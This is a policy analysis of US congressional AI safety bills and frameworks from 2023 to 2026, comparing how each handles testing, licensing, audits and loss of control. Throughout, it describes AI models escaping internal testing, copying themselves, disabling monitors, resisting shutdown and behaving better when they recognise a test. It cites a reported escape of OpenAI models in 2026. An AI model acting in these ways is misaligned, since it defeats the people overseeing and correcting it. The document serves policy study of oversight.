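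The framework also does not mention loss of control, autonomous action, self-copying or resistance to human commands, though it does not exclude them. It leaves open what tests before deployment should look for, so the oversight body could have tested whether a model tries to copy itself. A planned public database would have recorded significant adverse incidents and failures that cause harm, whatever their cause. The licensing body would have had enough authority to act on Russell's testimony, but no duty to do so.

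Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *The Blumenthal-Hawley Framework Outlines AI Safety Legislation that America Desperately Needs*. The centre, an advocacy group, also supported it. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. Two years later, he and Hawley introduced S. 2938, a bill that focuses on federal testing.

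### Four risks and a licence to release

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young led a working group that ran a series of AI Insight Forums. The session on December 6, 2023, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was devoted to long-term risk. Russell (2023) contributed *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* to that session, based partly on his July testimony. The working group's roadmap, published in May 2024, made policy recommendations but imposed no duties on developers. Outside groups pressed for more binding measures. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* recommended mandatory testing of advanced systems with publicly available weights.

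Romney, Reed, Moran and King had written to the same four leaders a month before the roadmap. In their letter, which appears in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Senator King's office, 2024), they acknowledged worries about disinformation, bias, fraud, elections and jobs, and asked that any comprehensive law also guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They cited warnings from the Defense Department, the intelligence community and several national security officials. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a novel weapon. They also cited a study in which testers got a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb.

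The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of this information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathers it for someone with no expertise. Nearly all their evidence concerned people who want to do harm. The letter's long list of other risks omits AI systems that act against everyone's wishes.

The framework itself, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It would have followed such a model through three stages:

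- **Hardware.** A company that sold or rented out a large amount of computing power for AI would report the transaction and vet the customer, with particular care over foreign customers.
- **Development.** The developer would notify the oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft and leaks.
- **Deployment.** The developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before release. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form.

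The tiers are sensible, since a model is much harder to misuse behind a company's own website than on someone else's computer. But the evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four named risks. A model that gave no help with weapons but regularly tried to disable its monitoring software would have qualified for the most permissive licence.

The sponsors did not settle who should administer the framework. One option was a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security threats. Another was the Commerce Department, because it houses the government's standards institute and export-control bureau. A third was the Energy Department, because it had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information. Congress could also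 create a new agency. Whichever body Congress chose would have to study and report on unforeseen risks, and this was the only requirement that could have covered loss of control.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* and pointed out that the senators had named no consequences for developers or computing providers who broke the rules. At this stage the sponsors were asking for comments, due by May 17, 2024.

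### What S. 5616 would have done

Eight months later the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill covered the same subject as their framework but replaced the proposed licence with a right of veto.

| | April 2024 framework | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Four options | AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department |
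| Notice before training | Required | Not required |
| Developer's duty before release | Undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence | Run the office's evaluation, send in the results and give written notice |
| Effect of government inaction | No licence, so no release | No express bar on release |
| Risks in the evaluation | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Penalties | None stated | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison |

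A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, with experience in national security, would have led the office. Eight other federal agencies and bureaus would each have lent it at least one employee. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, and the bill authorised $50 million for its work.

#### Covered models and data centres

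A covered model must have used more than 10^26 training operations and be either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States", which is an awkward condition in a law about models that nobody has released yet. Read strictly, it would exclude a model still in training unless the developer's own staff count as users. A court would probably avoid a reading that left the office with nothing to review, but the wording "intended for release in the United States" would have removed the doubt. The Secretary of Commerce could recommend changes to the definition every two years, but only Congress could make them.

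The bill also required owners of large data centres to report their names and locations. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Such a site would need about 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. A site with a fifth as many could train a covered model in two months without its operator having to report it. Without a requirement that developers give notice before training, the office might have learned of that model only when its developer was ready to release it.

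#### The take-home test

Developers would have run the main evaluation themselves, as a "take-home test", according to Senator Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The federal review office would have designed the test and a standard scoring guide. A developer would have submitted its results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model, and the review office could have asked for more material. Developers would also have had to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and report on how they had done so.

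The test measures danger against a baseline, which S. 5616 defines as how able a person would be to produce one of the five kinds of threat with no covered model to help. The bill gives no formula, but the simplest reading is

added risk = chance of success with the model − chance of success without any covered model.

If 1 in 1,000 amateurs could produce a pathogen unaided and 5 in 1,000 could do so with the model's help, the added risk would be 4 in 1,000. The baseline is a world without frontier models, so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by showing that a competitor's product already gave the same help.

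#### What the office could refuse

After receiving a notice, the Under Secretary could decide whether to open a review. The office would have 90 days from the date it accepted the notice. It could prohibit deployment only if it found insufficiently mitigated national security risks of the five listed kinds and told the developer within five days of finishing its review. If it missed that deadline, it would apparently lose the power to prohibit. A developer that received a prohibition would get an explanation, could ask for a second review with priority over others, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

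Hassan's office described a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but its structure comes close to creating such a presumption. It bars anyone from deploying a model that the review office has prohibited. It does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, so a company might release a model the day after submitting its results. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap with regulations on timing. Without them, a later prohibition could still make a company withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

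#### Penalties

The ten-year prison term applied only to someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. A company that skipped the evaluation would never have received a prohibition, so no one would have gone to prison. The company would instead have faced fines of up to $1 million a day and possibly a court order. A full year of violation would cost at most $365 million, which might look cheap to a company that expected billions from the model, though the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene much sooner.

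The Center for AI Policy said in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the bill offered a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". It recognised that the bill came too late to pass in that Congress and hoped the next one would use it as a blueprint.

### Misuse or misalignment?

Supporters and sponsors described the bill's coverage differently. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, said it would protect against both "misuse and misalignment". The sponsors, in the announcement from Hassan's office, mentioned only misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and foreign adversaries.

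The text of S. 5616 supports the sponsors' account. Its five findings refer to bad actors, terrorists, hostile states and weapons. Its definitions do not include autonomy, misalignment or escape from control. The closest wording is in the definition of red-teaming, which covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", a phrase that by itself could describe a model that lies to its developer. But the definition ends by referring to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and a later section limits the required red-teaming to reducing those risks. Another provision bars the Under Secretary from requiring evaluations for any other danger.

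MacKenzie could cite two parts of the bill that might have covered loss of control. The office would have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, starting no later than three years after enactment, and the bill did not limit those studies to weapons. The bill also leaves "cyber risks" undefined. A model that breaks into other computers without being instructed to surely poses such a risk, so testers looking for hacking ability might have found a model capable of escaping.

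The second opening is narrower in practice than its wording suggests. The baseline compares what a person can do with and without a frontier model, so there is no one to compare when a system acts on its own. The test would also have shown whether a model could break into a computer when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked. Two models with equal hacking skills could get the same score even if one ignored its operators.

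Another problem is that the bill ties review to deployment, which means the developer giving someone access to a model outside its own custody. A model used only inside the company would never have reached review. A model that copied itself to an outside server would not count as deployed either, because the developer took no action to release it. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 during internal testing, which does not trigger a review under S. 5616.

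### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, had raised these problems before the bill existed. In a letter to Romney's office on the last day for comments, MIRI (2024) called the April framework an excellent first step and asked the senators to widen it. It mainly argued that a catastrophe does not require a malicious user, because developers don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to predict what they will do in new situations. It gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in 2023 although nobody at Microsoft wanted it to. The harm was minor because the chatbot could do little, but a more capable system that could act by itself might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its weights elsewhere or manipulate its operators. OpenAI and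 Anthropic had already listed such behaviour as a risk in their own safety policies.

This led MIRI to ask for tests of model autonomy throughout development. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually has to wait until it is available, so testing before release may be early enough, but a model that tries to escape can do so during training or internal use. MIRI also wanted cybersecurity standards that guard against the model as well as thieves, although it noted that the same measures would at first help with both. S. 5616 would have required developers to protect their weights, which would have offered some indirect protection against escape.

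Two of the letter's other recommendations fared badly in the bill. MIRI wanted external audits, because companies should not grade their own homework, and the sponsors chose a take-home test. MIRI also wanted a regulator that could lower the computing threshold quickly. It estimated that the computation needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, 32 months after the framework's release in April 2024, matching a 10^26-operation model would take only

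10^26 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

A threshold that only Congress could change would have missed such a model by a wide margin.

### The case for a narrow bill

There are good reasons to begin with weapons. Amodei had told the Judiciary subcommittee that biological misuse was both severe and imminent, and that he expected it before truly autonomous systems. Misuse is also easier to test for. An examiner can ask experts to name the most dangerous steps in making a weapon, then check whether a novice with the model can perform them. MIRI agreed that testing for autonomy is much harder, because the examiner has to find everything a model can do and nobody yet knows how to be sure of that. Amodei warned that rules without reliable measurements would become a rubber stamp. A licence that declared a model controllable based on a poor test might be worse than no licence, because people would trust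 it.

The sponsors had political reasons too for focusing on a few risks. National security agencies had already endorsed their concerns, and a short list reassures companies that a new office won't gradually take charge of everything about AI. Romney and his colleagues also described their framework as adding to proposals about other risks, not replacing them.

These arguments justify starting with weapons, but not forbidding the office to add other risks later. Amodei argued for a single first test because regulators could add others later, which S. 5616 would not have let them do. If the office's biennial study had concluded that models were learning to evade their monitors, the Under Secretary would have had to report this to Congress and then keep testing only for weapons. A clause letting the office add a risk by regulation, once it had a credible test, would have met most of MIRI's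 objection without slowing the work on bioweapons.

Legislators could draft a wider scope in 2024, as California's did in Senate Bill 1047. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It also counted mass casualties from crimes that a model commits without human oversight as a "critical harm", according to CSET's comparison. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI later accepted the wider scope in principle, listing catastrophic loss-of-control scenarios alongside cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks that federal law should address.

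## Mandatory federal testing of advanced systems

S. 5616 would have let a federal office block a release, though only over weapons risks. Nearly nine months after that bill lapsed, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. It would have the Energy Department test for loss of control along with other dangers, but the department could not block a release based on the test results. The 2026 proposals assigned testing to other agencies, and only some included consequences for a bad result.

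### Which developers S. 2938 covers

Under section 3 of S. 2938, the duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A system is advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The bill sets no threshold for company size or revenue, so a start-up or university that trained such a system would have the same duties as OpenAI. A firm that retrains a large open model to read X-rays might have them too, since the bill gives no measure of "substantially".

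The sponsors apparently wanted the duties to begin early, because their definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. But they define an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^26 operations could argue that it has no duties until the model passes the threshold, a quarter of the way through. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the words about starting a run with almost no effect.

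The Secretary of Energy could write a rule with a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which, like a bill, must pass both chambers and go to the president. The sponsors could not have left approval to a single committee or chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal duties only through the full legislative process. They could have let the Secretary act alone, as Congress often does. Requiring a vote prevents the department from expanding its own authority, which was probably the sponsors' aim. It also makes the threshold very hard to change, because the bill provides no expedited procedure for getting the resolution past a committee or the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

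That rigidity would matter more each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. The programme would run for seven years, or 84 months, which allows 10.5 halvings. By the end, a developer could match a model that barely crossed the threshold at the start with

10^26 / 2^10.5 ≈ 7 × 10^22 operations.

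The trend may not last that long. But even at half the speed, about 3 × 10^24 operations would be enough, and the department would have no right to test the resulting system.

### From the first request to the report

Section 4 of the bill requires a developer to take part in the programme and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials the Secretary needs. These may include the system's code, training data, weights, details of its training and architecture, and its "interface engine", which is probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. The department could ask for all of this or for very little. The bill sets no deadline for responding and no procedure for contesting a request as unnecessary.

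The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The tests would be classified, and standardised so that officials could compare different companies' models. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try jailbreaks at least as good as those the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, the programme would also include independent third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations. The bill does not define "blind", which would normally mean that testers do not know whose model they are testing.

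Jailbreaking mostly shows what a model will do for a malicious user, so testing for loss of control requires other methods, which the bill leaves the department to design. Testers might give an agent a routine task in a simulated company network, order it to stop halfway through, and check whether it stopped and whether it accurately reported what happened.

After testing, the developer would get a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers evaluated. The programme would also develop "recommended" containment protocols, contingency plans and mitigations, but section 4 does not oblige the developer to adopt them.

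### Taking part without passing

Section 4(b) forbids deploying an advanced system unless the deployer is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires only taking part in the testing program and answering requests. A company that hands over everything could therefore legally release a model immediately, even if the red team found that the model disables its monitor in one of every 50 trials and the department recommended against release.

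Press accounts made the bill sound stricter than it is. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, reported that developers could not deploy their models until they met criteria set by the programme, but sections 4 and 5 contain no such criteria. Biometric Update was more accurate in reporting that developers would have to submit models for testing before bringing them to market. However, the bar on release does not require the department to have finished or even begun a test. If officials had not asked for anything, a company enrolled in the programme could probably release its model.

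This reading is weakest on the word "participate", which the bill never defines. A Secretary might claim that a developer who ignores the department's recommendations is not participating. That claim would be hard to defend, because the sponsors described the protocols as recommended and expressly gave the Secretary rulemaking power only over the definition of an advanced system.

S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking either duty or deploying in breach of them, a sum that S. 5616 used as a maximum. A company that submitted one document ten days late would owe at least $10 million. The bill has no grace period or special route of appeal, and it does not name the official who would seek the fine.

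The release bar would not stop a company from using a dangerous model itself, because to "deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system outside the developer's custody. The duty to cooperate would still let the department ask for the weights of an unreleased model and seek fines if the developer refused, although a laboratory might argue that a pure research model is not "for use in" commerce. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped while the company was testing them internally. If the programme had existed, the department might have tested those models first and warned OpenAI, but it could not have ordered the company to stop.

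The definition also fits chatbots slightly awkwardly, because their weights normally stay on the developer's servers. A lawyer could argue that such a system never leaves the developer's custody, but this argument would be unlikely to succeed because it would exempt most commercial products, including the ones the bill plainly targets.

### What the evidence is for

According to section 2, the programme is meant to give Congress data to base regulation on. The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the department took the full 90 days to start, it would have 270 days for testing, analysis and writing. The plan would cover self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisions, potential use as a weapon, and the ability to automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements,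 which could include the licence that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. It would also outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and assess whether the work needs a new agency or more money.

The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Section 4 has no expiry date of its own, but its duty to participate would have no effect without a programme.

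Section 5(b)(8) would have the programme develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. The department could write up nationalization as an option, but Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

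If Congress had enacted the bill on the day it was introduced, the programme would have opened by December 28, 2025, and the first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026. Tests could have been under way for six months before the OpenAI escape, and the recommendations could have arrived two months after it.

### Who would test under the 2026 proposals

The SAFE AI Act (Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act) is one of two easily confused bills in Senator Warner's July 2026 framework. It concerns AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described a testing and verification process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. Federal agencies could not buy systems capable of generating child sexual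 abuse material, so a company could lose government sales over a bad result. The bill does not address loss of control and is unrelated to the House outline that later used the same name.

Warner's frontier model bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover. The board would include government members and outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. It could revise its evaluations without a vote in Congress, so the bill could cover a small but dangerous model however little computation went into it. However, companies could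 be uncertain whether the law applied to them, because they would first need to know whether their model "could be modified" to perform well at dangerous tasks.

The NSA could not block a release. It would "share relevant guidance" on threats to the model, and on how foreign actors might use it to hack critical infrastructure, design weapons or conduct surveillance. Those subjects concern misuse and security, not a system that acts against its own operator. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that a provider would not have to fix what the testers found, and that the bill does not address what happens if testing is unfinished after 21 days. The White House already had a voluntary version in Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, which invites developers to offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

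The penalty in S. 5061 starts at $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. Before going to court, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and grant the NSA access. A company could therefore skip the test, wait for a notice, comply within the week and apparently pay nothing. This might be tolerable for a chatbot, but withdrawing a model would do little once the company had published the weights.

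By autumn Warner was pressing for quicker action. In a September Reuters interview, published by The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismissed talk of human extinction but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He faulted another Senate proposal for focusing on disclosure after an incident. With Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before public release, as Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. The sponsors tried to force a vote, but a Republican objection blocked the bill, according to Belmore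 (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. As reported, the bill resembles Warner's July bill more than S. 5616 because it would require developers to share their models but not to win approval for them.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile discussing a proposal that might have gone further. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model. A court would give the developer a neutral judge, but it would need a legal standard for "unsafe", which the senators had not settled.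 Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March also included a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including testing requirement*.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-part framework on October 7. It covers safety standards, testing and auditing, transparency, public-private partnerships, protections for people affected by AI decisions, and international cooperation. According to MeriTalk's summary, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and the listed risks include loss of human control and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. A single check at release would come too late to address the second risk, because an agent that escapes a test does so before release. Cantwell calls for continuous testing by government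 and independent experts, with private audits to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. Developers would also have to report certain incidents.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell had argued at an earlier hearing that federal agencies must lead the testing, and she wanted the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security involved. Her framework comes closest to setting a standard that systems must pass. But because it is only a framework, it has no statutory text specifying who could stop a developer that failed an audit.

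| Proposal | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department, with third parties where feasible | No fixed time | Report and recommendations; release still lawful |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance |
| Warner-Schatz-Kim bill | Federal government, with a safety board under the Commerce Department | Access before public release | The duty to share a model does not by itself block release |
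| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Government auditors | When the Commerce Secretary sends them | Possible block, open to challenge in federal court |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts | Continuously, with audits before release | Developer expected to meet federal safeguards before release; no penalty in MeriTalk's summary |

### Secrecy, stolen weights and staff

S. 2938 classifies all of the testing, including tests for loss of control. Secrecy is easy to justify for pathogen tests, because a public report that a certain model can help with a certain step in making a pathogen would tell terrorists which model to use. Publishing the results of loss-of-control tests would usually reveal less that could be misused. Classification would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the tests were any good, and some of the developer's engineers might need security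 clearances to read about faults they need to fix. The bill does not specify whether the plan for Congress would be public.

In an August 2026 letter, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained that that year's voluntary federal reviews used opaque standards to judge a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the Energy Department to publish how often each model resisted shutdown or deceived its testers, while keeping the methods classified where necessary.

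Collecting weights creates a different danger because a spy could steal every leading developer's models from one place if the department kept copies. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The department has guarded nuclear secrets for decades, so it is a better custodian than most agencies, but S. 2938 contains no rules on how to store the weights, who may copy them or when to delete them. The department could avoid much of the risk by testing models on the developer's own machines, which the bill permits because the Secretary decides what to request. Warner's S. 5061 leaves less room for this because it requires every covered provider to make its weights available.

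The shortage of people may be harder to solve. The government's specialist AI safety researchers work in the Commerce Department, not the Energy Department, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. S. 2938 does not direct Commerce to lend any of them to the Energy Department, and it authorises no money, whereas S. 5616 authorised $50 million. S. 2938 also defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which could make every new version a separate case.

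A little arithmetic shows where the work would pile up. If testers run n independent trials and see no escape attempt, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

3 / n.

To show that a model tries to escape in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials without an escape attempt. If each trial lasts four hours, 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in five days. At five minutes a transcript, people would need 2,500 hours to review the results. Finishing that review within the 21 days in Warner's bill would require about 21 full-time reviewers for one question about one model. Software can do some of the reading, but somebody has to check the software. The result also means little if the model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use.

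### Evidence first, or a power to refuse

Hawley and Blumenthal defend their bill by arguing that Congress should learn what these systems do before it writes permanent rules. This suits the state of the science, because a pass mark based on a poor test would be the rubber stamp that Dario Amodei warned of in 2023. A seven-year programme that produces data is also easier for sceptical colleagues to accept than a new licensing agency. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the bill arrived as President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach. When the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

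Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, supported S. 2938 in 2025 as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups called for mandatory safety standards set by the government and for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. S. 2938 by itself would provide neither, because its mandatory tests would not enforce a safety standard and would not have to take place before any deployment.

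Supporters can answer that an unfavorable report would still have some effect. A company that released a model after a federal warning could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger, and injured people might use the warning in court. Classifying the report weakens this answer considerably, because victims may never learn that it exists.

Officials might also invent their own pass mark. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and in practice limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Alarming secret test results from the Energy Department could give the White House reasons to request delays or limit releases more often, and developers would have no published standard to meet or dispute. Developers therefore have a reason to want a written pass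 mark, since it would limit officials as well as companies.

Congress could add a temporary hold to S. 2938 as a middle option between full licensing and no power at all. Any of a short list of test results would trigger the hold, such as a model repeatedly subverting its own shutdown. Testers can observe that behaviour fairly directly, so Congress could adopt the rule before there is a complete science of AI risk. The hold might last 60 days and then expire unless the government persuaded a court to extend it. It would also have to cover internal use, or the developer could keep running the model on its own network.

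## Published safety plans and independent audits

S. 2938 would have federal employees test the models, while the House proposals of 2026 rely mostly on the companies. A developer would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and be legally bound to follow it, and outside auditors would check its work. The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review. This approach suits a government with few specialists, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer. But a developer that writes its own rules can write easy ones, so much depends on the auditors' ability to challenge them.

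### The June draft

Section 111 of the Great American AI Act draft would have applied to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies above that threshold. Each company would have had a year from enactment to publish its safety plan, which the draft calls a "frontier AI framework".

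Each developer would also have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The IVO would check whether the developer was following its plan and the act, and judge whether the plan was good enough. It would report every six months, although one clause refers to audits every 12 months, probably a leftover from an earlier version.

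The fine was up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a breach counted as a new violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. That is most of the revenue of a company just above the threshold, but less than 2 percent of the revenue of one that takes in $20 billion.

The planning and audit duties would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the first audit came at the end of year one, a developer would have undergone four or five audits before the duties expired. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit rules it wrote in a hurry. It also discourages anyone from founding an IVO, since its whole market might disappear about two years after its first audit. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

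The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorises no money for it. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the licensing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

### Three tiers of developer

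The FRONTIER Act replaced the $500 million test with three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and are reapplied on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each release; incident reports |
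| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety plan, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The new test changes which companies are covered. A developer with annual revenue of $200 million and annual AI spending of $400 million would not have needed a plan under the June draft, but it is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million and annual AI spending of $250 million would have needed both a plan and an IVO under that draft. It now needs neither, because its spending over three years comes to only $750 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the top tier at roughly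 five companies.

The same commentary had criticized the June draft for ignoring well-funded laboratories with no revenue. It called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion and had published almost nothing about its work. It credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole, because the Act's lowest tier has no revenue test.

The gap is only partly closed. A large developer must pass the revenue test as well as the spending test, so a laboratory that sells nothing never has to publish a safety plan, however many billions it spends. A developer owes a transparency report only when it releases a model, so a laboratory that kept its best model internal would owe the government incident reports and little else. This exemption is especially risky for loss of control, because nobody outside the company would be checking a very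 capable system that its staff use every day. Congress could fix this by counting any developer that spends $1 billion as large, whatever its revenue.

Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to raise the revenue, spending and computing thresholds by regulation, but never to lower them. This makes sense for the dollar amounts, because inflation would otherwise bring smaller companies into the system each year. It makes much less sense for computing, because better training methods allow models to gain dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold. The limit also fits awkwardly with the section's requirement that the Under Secretary set each threshold where it will cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If those developers turn out to be smaller than Congress thought, the Under Secretary has no power to include them. The LessWrong commentary proposes that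 officials be able to lower the computing threshold but not raise it, though letting them do both seems better.

### What a safety plan must contain

Under section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's plan must explain how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests each model against them
- uses outside parties to check those tests and the safeguards
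- reviews the results before it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally
- protects its model weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the plan, and keeps the plan up to date

The decision about internal use matters most for loss of control because a model can escape before its release, as OpenAI's did. A plan under section 4(a) has to treat internal use as a decision the company makes after seeing test results, rather than an automatic step once training ends.

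Even so, the bill requires the company to describe how it decides but leaves the decision to the company. If a developer's plan allows internal use as long as a model disables its monitor in fewer than 5 percent of trials, a model that does so in 4 percent would pass. The bill sets no limit of its own, and neither the developer nor its compliance auditor has to assess whether 5 percent was sensible.

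The June draft had one more item, on managing the risk from internal use, "including such risk from such model circumventing an oversight mechanism", which the FRONTIER Act's list leaves out. The bill still covers internal risk elsewhere, for example in summaries that large developers would send the Under Secretary every three months, but a published plan no longer has to address a model that circumvents oversight. California's SB 53, one of the state laws the sponsors want to displace, does require that. The Under Secretary has to issue minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days of enactment and could restore the item then, but it would be safer to include it in the statute.

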